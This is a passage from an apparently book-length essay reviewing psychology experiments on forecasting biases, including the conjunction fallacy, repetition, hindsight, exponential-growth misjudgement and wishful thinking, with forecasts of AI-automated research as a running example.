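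Their subjects were 115 people attending an international congress on forecasting in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion with the suspension. The more specific scenario therefore seemed more than three times as likely, although it describes only one way relations could have been suspended.

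Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, and those in the first group may just not have thought of Poland. But people who read forecasts are usually in the same position, seeing one detailed scenario without a plainer version to compare it with. A scenario with named companies, dates and a laboratory accident supplies causes that make the ending feel likely, even though every added detail lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true. Sceptics benefit from the same effect when they tell a detailed story of an investment bubble, a crash and twenty years of stagnation instead of forecasting only that progress will slow.

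### Repeating an absurd statement

People who follow arguments about the future hear the same claims many times, which could make strange claims seem less strange without any new evidence. Psychologists have long known that people judge ordinary trivia truer if they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that earlier exposure made false news headlines seem more accurate, but not absurd statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

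That finding may reflect the way researchers record the answers. In a later experiment, 503 people judged 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious, as true or not true. They called 52 per cent of the repeated statements true and 48 per cent of the new ones, and the gap was widest for statements of middling plausibility. Repetition would produce this pattern even if it made every statement seem truer by the same small amount. For example, if a person calls a statement true when it feels at least 50 per cent true, and repetition adds 10 points, a statement at 45 rises to 55 and the person now calls it true. A statement at 5 rises to 15, but the person still calls it false, so the experimenter records no change.

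In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) used a finer scale to look for this hidden shift in ratings. They chose 16 highly implausible statements, such as the claim that elephants run faster than cheetahs. Each of 232 Americans saw eight of the statements five times, then rated all 16 from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). People rated repeated statements as slightly less false, at −41.2 on average, compared with −43.6 for new ones. The effect size, d, was 0.28, meaning the gap was a little over a quarter of the typical spread between people's answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

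Repetition made absurd statements seem truer by about 2.4 points out of 100, but people still firmly rejected them. Because Lacassagne and colleagues changed both the number of repetitions and the scale, they couldn't tell which change had revealed the effect. They also reported that 28 per cent of participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, and suggested that some people may treat familiarity as a sign of falsehood. That is possible, but the supporting test is weak. They selected the participants who had rated repeated statements lower, then showed that this group's average difference was below zero, which the selection guaranteed. With only eight statements of each kind per person, chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower.

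If repetition affects belief in forecasts too, an engineer who hears every day that machines will soon do all research will find the idea somewhat more credible than the evidence warrants, and a lawyer who keeps hearing that it's science fiction will find it somewhat less credible. The measured effect is too small for five readings to make someone believe a claim they scoffed at. But nobody in the experiment read a claim hundreds of times over several years from people they respected, and in real life those people may also be passing on evidence.

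### Why the past looks predictable

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, makes it harder for people to learn from past surprises how often strange things happen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began research on this bias. Several hundred Israeli students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. The others also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, and that sentence was false three times out of four.

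Students who were not told how the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Students told that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among students told no ending. Across the events studied, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered important. That British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed highly relevant to students who believed the British had won, but much less relevant to those who believed they had lost.

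This first experiment doesn't prove an error, because a knowledgeable person might reasonably learn something from an outcome. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known the ending. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who really didn't know it. A further 94 students guessed how others had answered without knowing the ending, and their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high. In terms of odds, reporting an outcome had, on average, the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, whereas the right ratio for recovering one's earlier opinion is 1.

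The shift in odds was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. This would make it especially hard for people to learn about strange events, because the odds would shift most for the biggest surprises. Fischhoff also describes a study of real predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Events they had called extremely unlikely or impossible happened more often than their estimates implied. When they tried to recall their estimates up to six months later, they remembered almost no cases in which something they had thought unlikely had occurred, so they lost most of the evidence that they had been too dismissive.

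Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, studied hindsight bias in judgments of scientific research, which outsiders often dismiss as a waste of money because the findings seem obvious. Their subjects read about experiments, including one that injected a virgin rat with a mother rat's blood to see whether it would behave maternally. Some were told the result of the first trial, while others were asked what they would expect if the first trial had that result. Those who were told the result were more confident that further trials would repeat it. Hindsight can thus affect forecasts as well as memories, because people expect a result that now seems inevitable to happen again.

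Replications mostly support these findings. Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated both experiments in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. With 890 people, they found an average d of 0.60 for Fischhoff's task of ignoring a known outcome. They repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's task with 608 people, and *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives an average d of 0.40 for that repeat. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failures to replicate Fischhoff, in 2024 and 2025, both by researchers who were also studying symptoms of depression. These failures suggest that the effect does not appear every time, but they are weaker evidence against hindsight bias in general, which researchers have found with many other methods and in settings such as medical diagnosis and court judgments.

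*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, at the extreme, people who find the past unsurprising may often be surprised by the future. It also reports that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect.

### From an ordinary past to an absurd future

Yudkowsky had built a similar argument on this research in *Why Is the Future So Absurd?*. He began with hindsight, arguing that people who read a history book connecting three causes to an event conclude that they could have foreseen it, and forget that contemporaries had a hundred other possible causes to consider. He then argued that people looking back see changes away from conditions they find absurd, such as nearly everyone being a peasant or women not having the vote, and towards conditions they find normal. They learn from this that the world grows less absurd over time, so they expect the future to be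 a tidier version of the present.

Yudkowsky suggested imagining history in reverse to counter this. If all your electrical appliances disappeared tomorrow and you became a peasant farmer, the change would feel bizarre, and the real future ought to feel at least as bizarre, even if it is better. One commenter said that films made in the 1940s and 1950s seemed much more alien to him than recent films set hundreds of years in the future. Yudkowsky also gave the example of people in the 16th century burning cats for entertainment. He meant to show that readers blame the strange character of the people when they should notice how strange the times were. Another commenter replied that the burning was part of a religious festival and that nobody at the time would have thought of it as like going to the cinema. The correction rather supports Yudkowsky's point, since it makes the period harder to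 understand from the present.

The experiments support only the first part of his argument. Fischhoff's students overestimated how predictable past outcomes had been, and the people who forecast Nixon's visits forgot how often they had been surprised. But the studies did not test how people judge whether history moves from the absurd to the normal, or whether hindsight leads them to give strange forecasts lower probabilities. Hindsight could have the opposite effect. An enthusiast who now thinks the rise of the internet was inevitable may conclude that the next large change is equally easy to foresee, and give a high probability to the one he has in mind.

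Yudkowsky also suspected that people picturing the future think of a single change no greater than the largest one in their own lifetime, much as people who live on flood plains tend to treat the largest flood they remember as an upper limit. This explanation doesn't depend on history seeming normal. A real future contains many changes at once, and a forecast that included twenty of them would sound absurd. One commenter pointed out that this would produce errors in both directions. People may expect another change the size of the internet in the next five years and not get it, but over twenty years they will overlook the smaller changes that add up to more.

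This can be right even though Tversky and Kahneman found that people believe detailed stories too readily. As the previous chapter showed, each strange forecast can be unlikely even when something strange is very likely to happen. People may overestimate the chance of three particular changes in a well-told story while underestimating the chance of a future with many changes that nobody has named.

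### Growth that people underestimate

People can underestimate future change even when nothing about it seems absurd to them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue a series of numbers that rose by a constant factor. In one version, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and people had to estimate its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. Someone who added the latest annual rise of 93 for each of the five years would answer 613, less than 3 per cent of the correct figure.

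In their 1975 experiments on exponential growth, Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it was not unusual for two thirds of their subjects to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The faster the growth, the worse the underestimate. Subjects made the error with both graphs and numbers, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers. Later researchers found the same error outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked it to underestimating how savings accumulate, borrowing more and saving less among American households. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, found it in Americans' judgements of the pandemic in March 2020. In their studies, instructions to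 avoid the error raised people's estimates, so it may be easier to correct than the 1975 experiments suggested.

People underestimate compound interest even though nobody thinks it is absurd. The same error could explain underestimates of recent AI progress (compared with actual progress in a later chapter). But absurdity bias and the growth error should lead to different reactions when a person is shown the calculation that leads to 22,000. If she merely extended the series badly, she should accept the figure once she has checked the multiplication. If she is reacting to strangeness, she should resist the figure as soon as she hears it, and checking the multiplication should help her no more than it helps the balloon sceptic.

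Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long argued that people's intuitions about technology are linear while technology grows exponentially. Yudkowsky doubted the argument in this form. A 20 per cent increase in a computer's speed probably feels the same whether the machine is slow or fast. If people perceive change proportionally, steady exponential growth feels like a constant rate of change, and extending it in a straight line gives about the right answer. He did agree with Kurzweil that technology helps produce more technology and so speeds up over thousands of years, whether or not its growth follows a smooth curve.

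These experiments could not detect the enthusiast's error of assuming that exponential growth will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria's answer was correct because they had defined the series as exponential, but real growth often slows. If the pollution index had levelled off at 600 because the factories ran out of coal, the people who answered 613 would have been closer than anyone who extrapolated exponentially. A person who has learned to distrust linear intuition still has to judge whether the growth will last.

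### What reviewers do with novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied experts spending real money, whereas laypeople answering questions about elephants and Gurkhas have little at stake and little relevant knowledge. A leading American medical university invited research proposals on diabetes and received 150. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who gave 2,130 scores in total. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in published research.

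Highly novel proposals got lower scores. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty. At that rate, a proposal in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 41st percentile if it were two standard deviations more novel. A drop of that size is modest, but enough to lose a grant when only the top few proposals win one.

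This study is the clearest evidence that people who know a subject react against the unfamiliar, but it doesn't establish that they are wrong to do so. It compared reviewers' scores with how novel the proposals were, not with how the research turned out. If novel projects fail more often, some penalty for novelty is justified. The 2012 version also reports that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty. Most of it may therefore have little to do with believing that a project wouldn't work, so it may not be absurdity bias, which is defined here as a mistake about what is true or will happen.

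Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. This complicates the idea, from the previous chapter, that a specialist's sense of the absurd deserves more trust than a layman's. A specialist may score nearby work harshly because she sees its real faults, or because she holds it to an unusually high standard. If the second explanation is right, the chemist's low opinion of automated laboratories may partly reflect how well she knows laboratories, and may not mean that she has found an obstacle.

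### Guessing which findings are real

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested how well people's sense of implausibility predicts whether social-science findings replicate. They gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 prominent findings that other scientists had already tried to replicate, with mixed results. Participants who saw only the descriptions guessed the result of the replication correctly 59 per cent of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was guessed correctly 67 per cent of the time.

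Random guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, so the descriptions evidently helped. If people were equally accurate about findings that replicated and findings that didn't, a prediction of "won't replicate" has a likelihood ratio of 41 ÷ 59, or about 0.69. That would lower a prior of 50 per cent to 41 per cent, and a prior of 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. The invented example of long-range forecasts in the previous chapter used a ratio of 5 to 9, or 0.56, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a claim. These laypeople were therefore right to consider implausibility, provided they gave it only a little weight, and most of them would have done better by looking at the evidence too.

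It's doubtful that even this modest ratio applies to radical claims. The findings concerned how people behave, and every participant had decades of experience with people. No one has such experience with machines in 2050. On the other hand, 0.69 describes one person's guess, and the average of many guesses may contain more information. People can also use easily obtained clues other than plausibility. The Psychologist reports that Wu Youyou and colleagues found that psychology papers were more likely to replicate when their authors had stronger records of publication and citation. Someone assessing a strange forecast can similarly check how the forecaster's earlier ones turned out.

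### An experiment nobody has run

Sherman and colleagues' study of hard-to-picture symptoms and Boudreau and colleagues' study of novel proposals both came close to testing absurdity bias directly. But nothing in the first study was absurd, and the novel proposals in the second may have been worse than the others. Strangeness can be real evidence against a claim, so it may be rational to believe a strange claim less. A direct test therefore needs a setting in which strangeness is known to carry no information about whether a claim is true.

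An experiment could use a coin toss to make how odd a forecast sounds independent of whether it came true. Researchers would take 100 old forecasts about minor technologies whose outcomes almost nobody knows, of which, say, 40 came true. They would write each forecast in two ways that mean the same thing. The plain version might be "a camera in the refrigerator will warn people when the milk is going off", and the odd version "a glass eye in the cold box will watch the milk and speak up before it turns". A separate panel would check that the two versions describe the same device and are equally pleasant, because otherwise the test would also measure wishful thinking. The researchers would tell participants that 40 of the 100 forecasts came true, that a computer chose one at random, and that a coin toss decided its wording.

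The wording then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so over many participants, the average probability they give should be the same for plain and odd wordings. If it were 40 per cent for the plain versions and 30 for the odd ones, the 10-point gap would be the first measurement of absurdity bias. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.28, as small as the one Lacassagne and colleagues found for repetition, a study would need about 200 people in each group (by the usual formula, 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.28)²), which an ordinary psychology department could easily recruit.

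A second stage would test how people treat evidence. All participants would learn that a method that is right nine times in ten, whether a forecast is true or false, indicates that this one came true. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it should raise a probability of 40 per cent to about 86. If participants who started lower because of the odd wording raised their odds by the full factor of 9, their only error would be in their starting point, and more evidence would gradually correct it. If they raised their odds by less, the odd wording would also be reducing the weight they gave the evidence, and they could keep doubting a true forecast long after the plain-wording group had accepted it.

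Odd wording makes a claim only mildly strange, while the claim that machines will do all research is strange however it is phrased. To study something closer to that kind of strangeness, an experimenter could have one group spend several weeks with stories and pictures in which an invented technology is commonplace, while another group sees equally pleasant material about something else. Both groups would then receive the same evidence about whether the technology will arrive and estimate the probability that it will. If the first group gave a higher probability, the experimenter would still have to work out how much of the difference arose because the technology seemed less strange to them, and how much came from the ordinary effects of imagining it and seeing it repeatedly.

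## Experiments on wishful thinking

Researchers have tested the effects of desire much more directly than those of strangeness, because it is easy to give people a reason to want something, such as money or the threat of an electric shock. The results conflict, but people tend to misjudge evidence when the truth could mean pain or loss for them, or when it reflects on their political party or their own ability. When an outcome would simply be pleasant, experimenters have often found no bias. Where experimenters measured a bias most carefully, it was about 4 to 17 percentage points. A bias of that size matters, but it can't by itself explain why one person gives a forecast a 1 per cent chance of coming true and another gives it 90.

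### Checking bad news twice

Kunda argued that people need a justification for believing what they want. If so, they have a reason to look for flaws in unwelcome evidence but can just accept evidence they welcome. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, demonstrated this difference with a fake medical test. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, supposedly to find out whether they lacked a certain enzyme. The enzyme was invented, and the strip never changed colour. The experimenters told some students that a colour change would mean they had the deficiency, so the unchanged strip was good news, and told others that it would mean they were healthy. Students who seemed to be getting the bad result waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to repeat the test.

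Repeating a medical test is sensible, but repeating it only after bad results makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose a real test misses the deficiency one time in ten. A woman who has the deficiency and takes the test once has a 10 per cent chance of false reassurance. If she keeps testing until she gets a good result, up to three tests in all, that chance rises to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), even though each test is fair and she can honestly say that she was thorough. The chemist does much the same if she searches each report of a successful robot laboratory for flaws but accepts reports of failures without checking them.

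Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who had no preferred answer and only wanted to be right. Those who learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several common errors, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first. Learning this after seeing the evidence, but before making the judgement, had no effect. The errors therefore seem to arise while people are taking in the evidence.

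### The price of a pleasant belief

Economists usually treat wishful thinking as a bargain. Believing in a cure makes the man with the nerve disease happier today, and he goes on raising his hopes until the extra happiness no longer makes up for the cost. Economists disagree about what the cost is. In a model by Brunnermeier and Parker, it is the harm that comes from acting on a false belief, for instance if he saves nothing for his future care. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, assume a psychological cost instead, such as the strain of avoiding information or rearranging one's memories. They conclude that it is easier to talk a wishful thinker into a gamble with a large prize than into a precaution. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, use a similar cost, and in a simple case of their model a desire changes a person's odds just as evidence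 would:

odds believed = honest odds × e^(stake ÷ cost)

The stake is how much better off a person would be if the claim came true, and the cost measures how hard he finds it to deceive himself. If his honest estimate is 10 per cent and his stake equals his cost, he will put the probability at 23 per cent. If the stake is twice the cost, he will put it at 45 per cent. His wish should have a likelihood ratio of 1, but he treats it as evidence with a ratio of about 2.7 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

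### Why disagreement alone proves no motive

Ditto and Lopez's result could have an explanation other than wishful thinking. Most healthy students have good reason to doubt that they lack an enzyme, and anyone should double-check a surprising result, whether or not it is welcome. This is the objection critics raised in the 1970s, and a worked example shows how much prior beliefs can affect a judgment even when desire plays no part.

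Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that machines will run most chemistry laboratories by 2040, and a chemist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also, unrealistically, that neither of them cares about the answer. An analyst tells them the claim is false. She is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time or a fraud who tosses a coin. The engineer and the chemist each use what they already believe to work out how likely an expert would be to say "false", and compare that with the fraud's 50 per cent.

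| | Engineer (claim 80% likely) | Chemist (claim 20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an expert says "false" | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 |
| Chance that a fraud says "false" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the analyst is an expert | 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) = 34% | 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) = 60% |

The engineer concludes that the analyst is probably a fraud, and the chemist concludes that she is probably an expert. Both have applied the same rule correctly, though anyone who overheard them would suspect that each trusts only people who agree with them. Both have also become less confident in the claim itself. The analyst has a 0.3 chance of saying "false" if the claim is true and a 0.7 chance if it isn't, so her report lowers the engineer's estimate from 80 to 63 per cent and the chemist's from 20 to 10. Real engineers and chemists may well have motives too, but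 their disagreement about the analyst isn't evidence that they do.

A bystander who gives the claim exactly 50 per cent, by contrast, would expect an expert to say "false" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as the fraud. He therefore learns nothing about the analyst from her report. If he trusted her more after hearing what he wanted to hear, his prior could not be the reason.

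### Testing people against their own guesses

One question in the economist Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States in 2008, which was 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Subjects answered with the median of their beliefs, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Subjects estimated how likely it was to be from True News, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

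Someone who guessed 50 and someone who guessed 70 read messages about different numbers, but each had just said that the truth was equally likely to be above or below their guess. Whether the message said "greater" or "less" should therefore not have affected their trust in the source. But a Republican who wanted to believe that crime rose under Obama had a motive to trust "greater", and a Democrat had a motive to trust "less".

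Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018. The 897 people who preferred one party to the other rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was clear on eight of nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and was wider among stronger partisans. Education, income, age and gender made little difference. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people apparently both favoured welcome messages and discounted unwelcome ones. They also put more trust in messages saying they had done better than other people in the experiment.

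On the political topics, subjects trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones. A false message always pointed further in the direction of a subject's existing error, and that error probably reflected what she already wanted to believe. On neutral topics, subjects did not trust the false messages more.

Thaler considered several other explanations. Subjects may have misunderstood what a median is, but the result was much the same among those whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. They may also have been cheering for their side without believing what they said. But then they would have done so in their original guess too, and would have had no reason to move further towards their party's view after the message, as they tended to do. He found it harder to rule out that people's second thoughts are more partisan than their first, although subjects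 spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones. A replication a year later, with hypotheses registered in advance, confirmed the main results.

The size of the effect is easier to judge in odds. Average trust in the political messages was about 57 per cent, so the 9-point gap corresponds to roughly 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones, and the odds differ by a factor of about 1.45. Learning an outcome shifted people's odds by a factor of about 2 in Fischhoff's hindsight experiments, so party loyalty distorted judgement somewhat less in this setting than hindsight did in those experiments.

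### Good news about other people

*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) uses the same method to test whether widely shared hopes, such as that fewer children will die of leukaemia, also distort judgement. Subjects estimated, for example, the share of children with one form of leukaemia who survive for at least five years, and then judged a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. The answer could cheer them up or depress them, but it didn't reflect on them or their party.

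Across two experiments with more than 1,500 people, subjects rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news. The standard error was 0.7 points, which makes an effect of even 2 points in either direction unlikely. The method could detect bias, since subjects in the first experiment rated news that favoured their party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had performed well 8.5 points more likely. People whose first guesses were hopeful were no more inclined than others to trust good news, so the average did not hide opposite biases in optimists and pessimists.

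This result counts against the simple view that people believe whatever makes them happy. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss an alternative, that motivated reasoning depends on how central the matter is to a person's self-image. A coffee drinker who disputes a study on the dangers of coffee may be defending her identity as a coffee drinker more than the pleasure of her next cup. They think this idea is promising but not established, and they cite research that found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to anyone's identity.

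### Prizes that produced no bias

Before Thaler, most laboratory work on wishful thinking gave people a stake in a chance event and asked what they expected. Much of the doubt about the effect comes from Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review of this work. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the review's result as evidence that desire affects people's predictions but not their stated confidence or probabilities. For example, a player who wins money if the next card is red may predict red while knowing that half the pack is black. He has to give an answer, and can choose the one he wants without believing it is more likely. If the same holds for technology, "Will it happen by 2045?" should attract more wishful answers than "How likely is it to happen by 2045?".

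Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) ran a series of experiments to test whether people judge outcomes to be more likely when they stand to gain from them. They found little sign of this, and called their paper *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. Economists have since had trouble finding the effect too. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Mayraz found wishful thinking in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate it and found a tendency towards pessimism. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron (2021) found no sign that people respond more to good news than to bad news about their chances of winning money.

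In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler lists three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five that found no difference. He suspects that other errors hid the effect. People in these experiments react too little to any news, and that large error makes a small bias towards good news hard to see. Engelmann and colleagues note that almost all of these experiments gave people something to hope for but nothing to fear.

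### Threatened shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues began by showing sixty people in Amsterdam a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and asking whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The experimenters adjusted the shock to each person's pain tolerance. People's answers didn't affect whether the shock came, and they could win up to €20 for judging correctly, so they had every reason to report what they saw. They correctly judged 72.3 per cent of the harmless patches and 68.6 per cent of the threatening ones.

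The gap between those two numbers measures wishful thinking, since people who hope to avoid a shock tend to see the harmless tilt. Later experiments took place online and replaced the shocks with losses of money.

| Task | People | Threat | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| Tilt of one patch | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| General tilt of eight patches | 426 | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
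| Majority colour of 100 dots | 407 | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | Losing £0.50 | About 14 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | Missing a gain of £0.50 | About −5 |

People deceived themselves more when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patches with a clear or moderate tilt and about 8 points for the hardest ones. The next three experiments also produced larger gaps on harder patterns. Some people were consistently more wishful than others, and those who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to be more biased.

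Engelmann and colleagues started from a model in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against the harm it can do, much like the other economists' models. It predicted that a larger bonus for accuracy would shrink the bias and a larger threatened loss would increase it. The results gave little support to either prediction. Multiplying the bonus by as much as 200, from 5 pence to £10, made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but it did not reduce the overall gap. Raising the threatened loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by less than 3 points, which could have been chance.

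In the dot task, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether more of the dots were red or blue, so they could count them if they wanted to. A higher bonus did reduce the bias among people who sometimes counted. The 36 people who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who never did, and they showed little bias at any bonus. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that people don't weigh up what they lose by deceiving themselves. Money reduces the bias only if it leads people to collect better evidence, because clear evidence leaves less room for wishful thinking.

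The last two rows of the table come from one experiment, which compared hope with fear directly. Half of the people began with £16 and lost 50 pence each time one of the patterns appeared. The other half gained 50 pence each time it appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. People who stood to lose showed a large bias, while people who stood to gain were slightly pessimistic. Part of that pessimism may have been a form of insurance, since answering "no gain" gave people a chance at the accuracy bonus in the rounds where they gained nothing. The pessimism was small and statistically insignificant among people who said they liked taking risks. Either way, the experiment offers a good explanation for why so many earlier studies using prizes had found no wishful thinking.

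### Football fans who never learn

These tasks lasted minutes, and subjects had no prior attachment to left or right tilts. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) studied people with long-standing loyalties, collecting predictions from American professional football fans every week of the 2008 season. The fans were too optimistic about the teams they liked, even though they earned money for accuracy and saw the results every weekend. Their optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

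A fan's optimism could have sources other than desire, since he may know more about his own team than other people do, or hear mostly from others who support it. Massey and colleagues separated these influences by using differences in which teams people liked and which teams played each other, and concluded that desire was responsible. Engelmann and colleagues cite later work by Simmons and Massey in which offering fans up to $50 for an accurate prediction did not correct their optimism. As with the tilted patches, payment could not help people know what they had no way of finding out. But the fans also failed to learn that their hopes usually misled them, which they could have learned from experience.

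### A dispute over optimistic updating

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) reported what looked like wishful thinking about people's own lives. Their subjects estimated their chances of suffering misfortunes such as a serious illness, learned how common each one was, and then estimated their own chances again. They changed their estimates more after good news (the misfortune was less common than they had estimated for themselves) than after bad news (it was more common).

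Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. For example, a woman might think that 20 per cent of people get a certain illness, but that her own risk is only 10 per cent because she is fit. She then learns that the true average is 15 per cent. An experimenter who compares 15 with her own 10 will count this as bad news and expect her to raise her estimate. But the news is good, because the illness is rarer than she thought. If she still believes that her fitness lowers her odds by the same factor, she should reduce her estimate to about 7 per cent. The experimenter would then wrongly record that she had ignored bad news.

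Mistakes in the other direction occur when somebody thinks her risk is above average. But if more people think they are below average, more of the mistakes will be on the side of bad news, and the group will look optimistic. Burton and colleagues (2022) tested this suspicion with events that people neither want nor fear. They found the same lopsided updating, which desire can't have caused. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that the original studies did not experimentally vary what people wanted. Experiments of this type are weak evidence that people are biased when they update beliefs about their own futures, although the critics have not proved that people are unbiased.

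### Avoiding a test and disliking a remedy

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether someone has inherited it years before symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk and found that few took the test. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their health. They made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

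These people had much more at stake than a lost pound, and their behaviour matches the economists' account, in which a person avoids information that would destroy a comforting belief. However, Engelmann and colleagues warn that nobody randomly assigned these people a reason to be optimistic. They may have been optimistic because they felt well, or because they misunderstood how inheritance works. Declining the test can also be sensible for someone who would rather not live with a certain answer, provided she remembers that she is still at risk.

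In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike its remedy. In their experiments, American Republicans were more willing to accept a scientific claim about global warming after reading about free-market remedies than about government regulation. The effect also appeared among supporters of gun control, who played down the danger from violent burglars when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

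The experimenters decided which remedy people read about, so differences in prior belief about the climate can't explain the result. A remedy is also no evidence about whether the problem exists. But readers may have drawn conclusions about the source. A text that recommends regulation might look to a Republican like the work of political opponents, and even a reader with no wish to reject it might then trust it less, as the engineer trusted the analyst less. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the related idea of persuading people by connecting a policy to values they already hold. For example, talk of protecting God's creation may win a conservative over to climate policy more easily than talk of the limits of capitalism.

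### From minutes to decades

Long-range forecasts of technology involve ambiguous evidence and almost no feedback, two conditions that made wishful thinking worse or more persistent in these experiments. Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking when the evidence was hardest to make out. Football fans failed to correct themselves even with a result every week, so a person who waits twenty years for a single result has little chance of doing so. A forecaster can still do something like counting the dots, by looking up how similar forecasts turned out or how fast a technology has improved. After that, a larger reward for accuracy is unlikely to make her more objective about whatever remains unclear.

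The chemist is like the subjects who stood to lose something. The claim threatens her career, which gives her both a fear and a self-image to protect. The engineer is more like Thaler's subjects who learned that they had done better than others, because he wants to believe that his own work is important. The sizes of these effects don't carry over exactly to either case. Engelmann and colleagues say that their effects depended heavily on the setting, and a shock due within eight seconds may frighten people in a way that losing a job in fifteen years does not.

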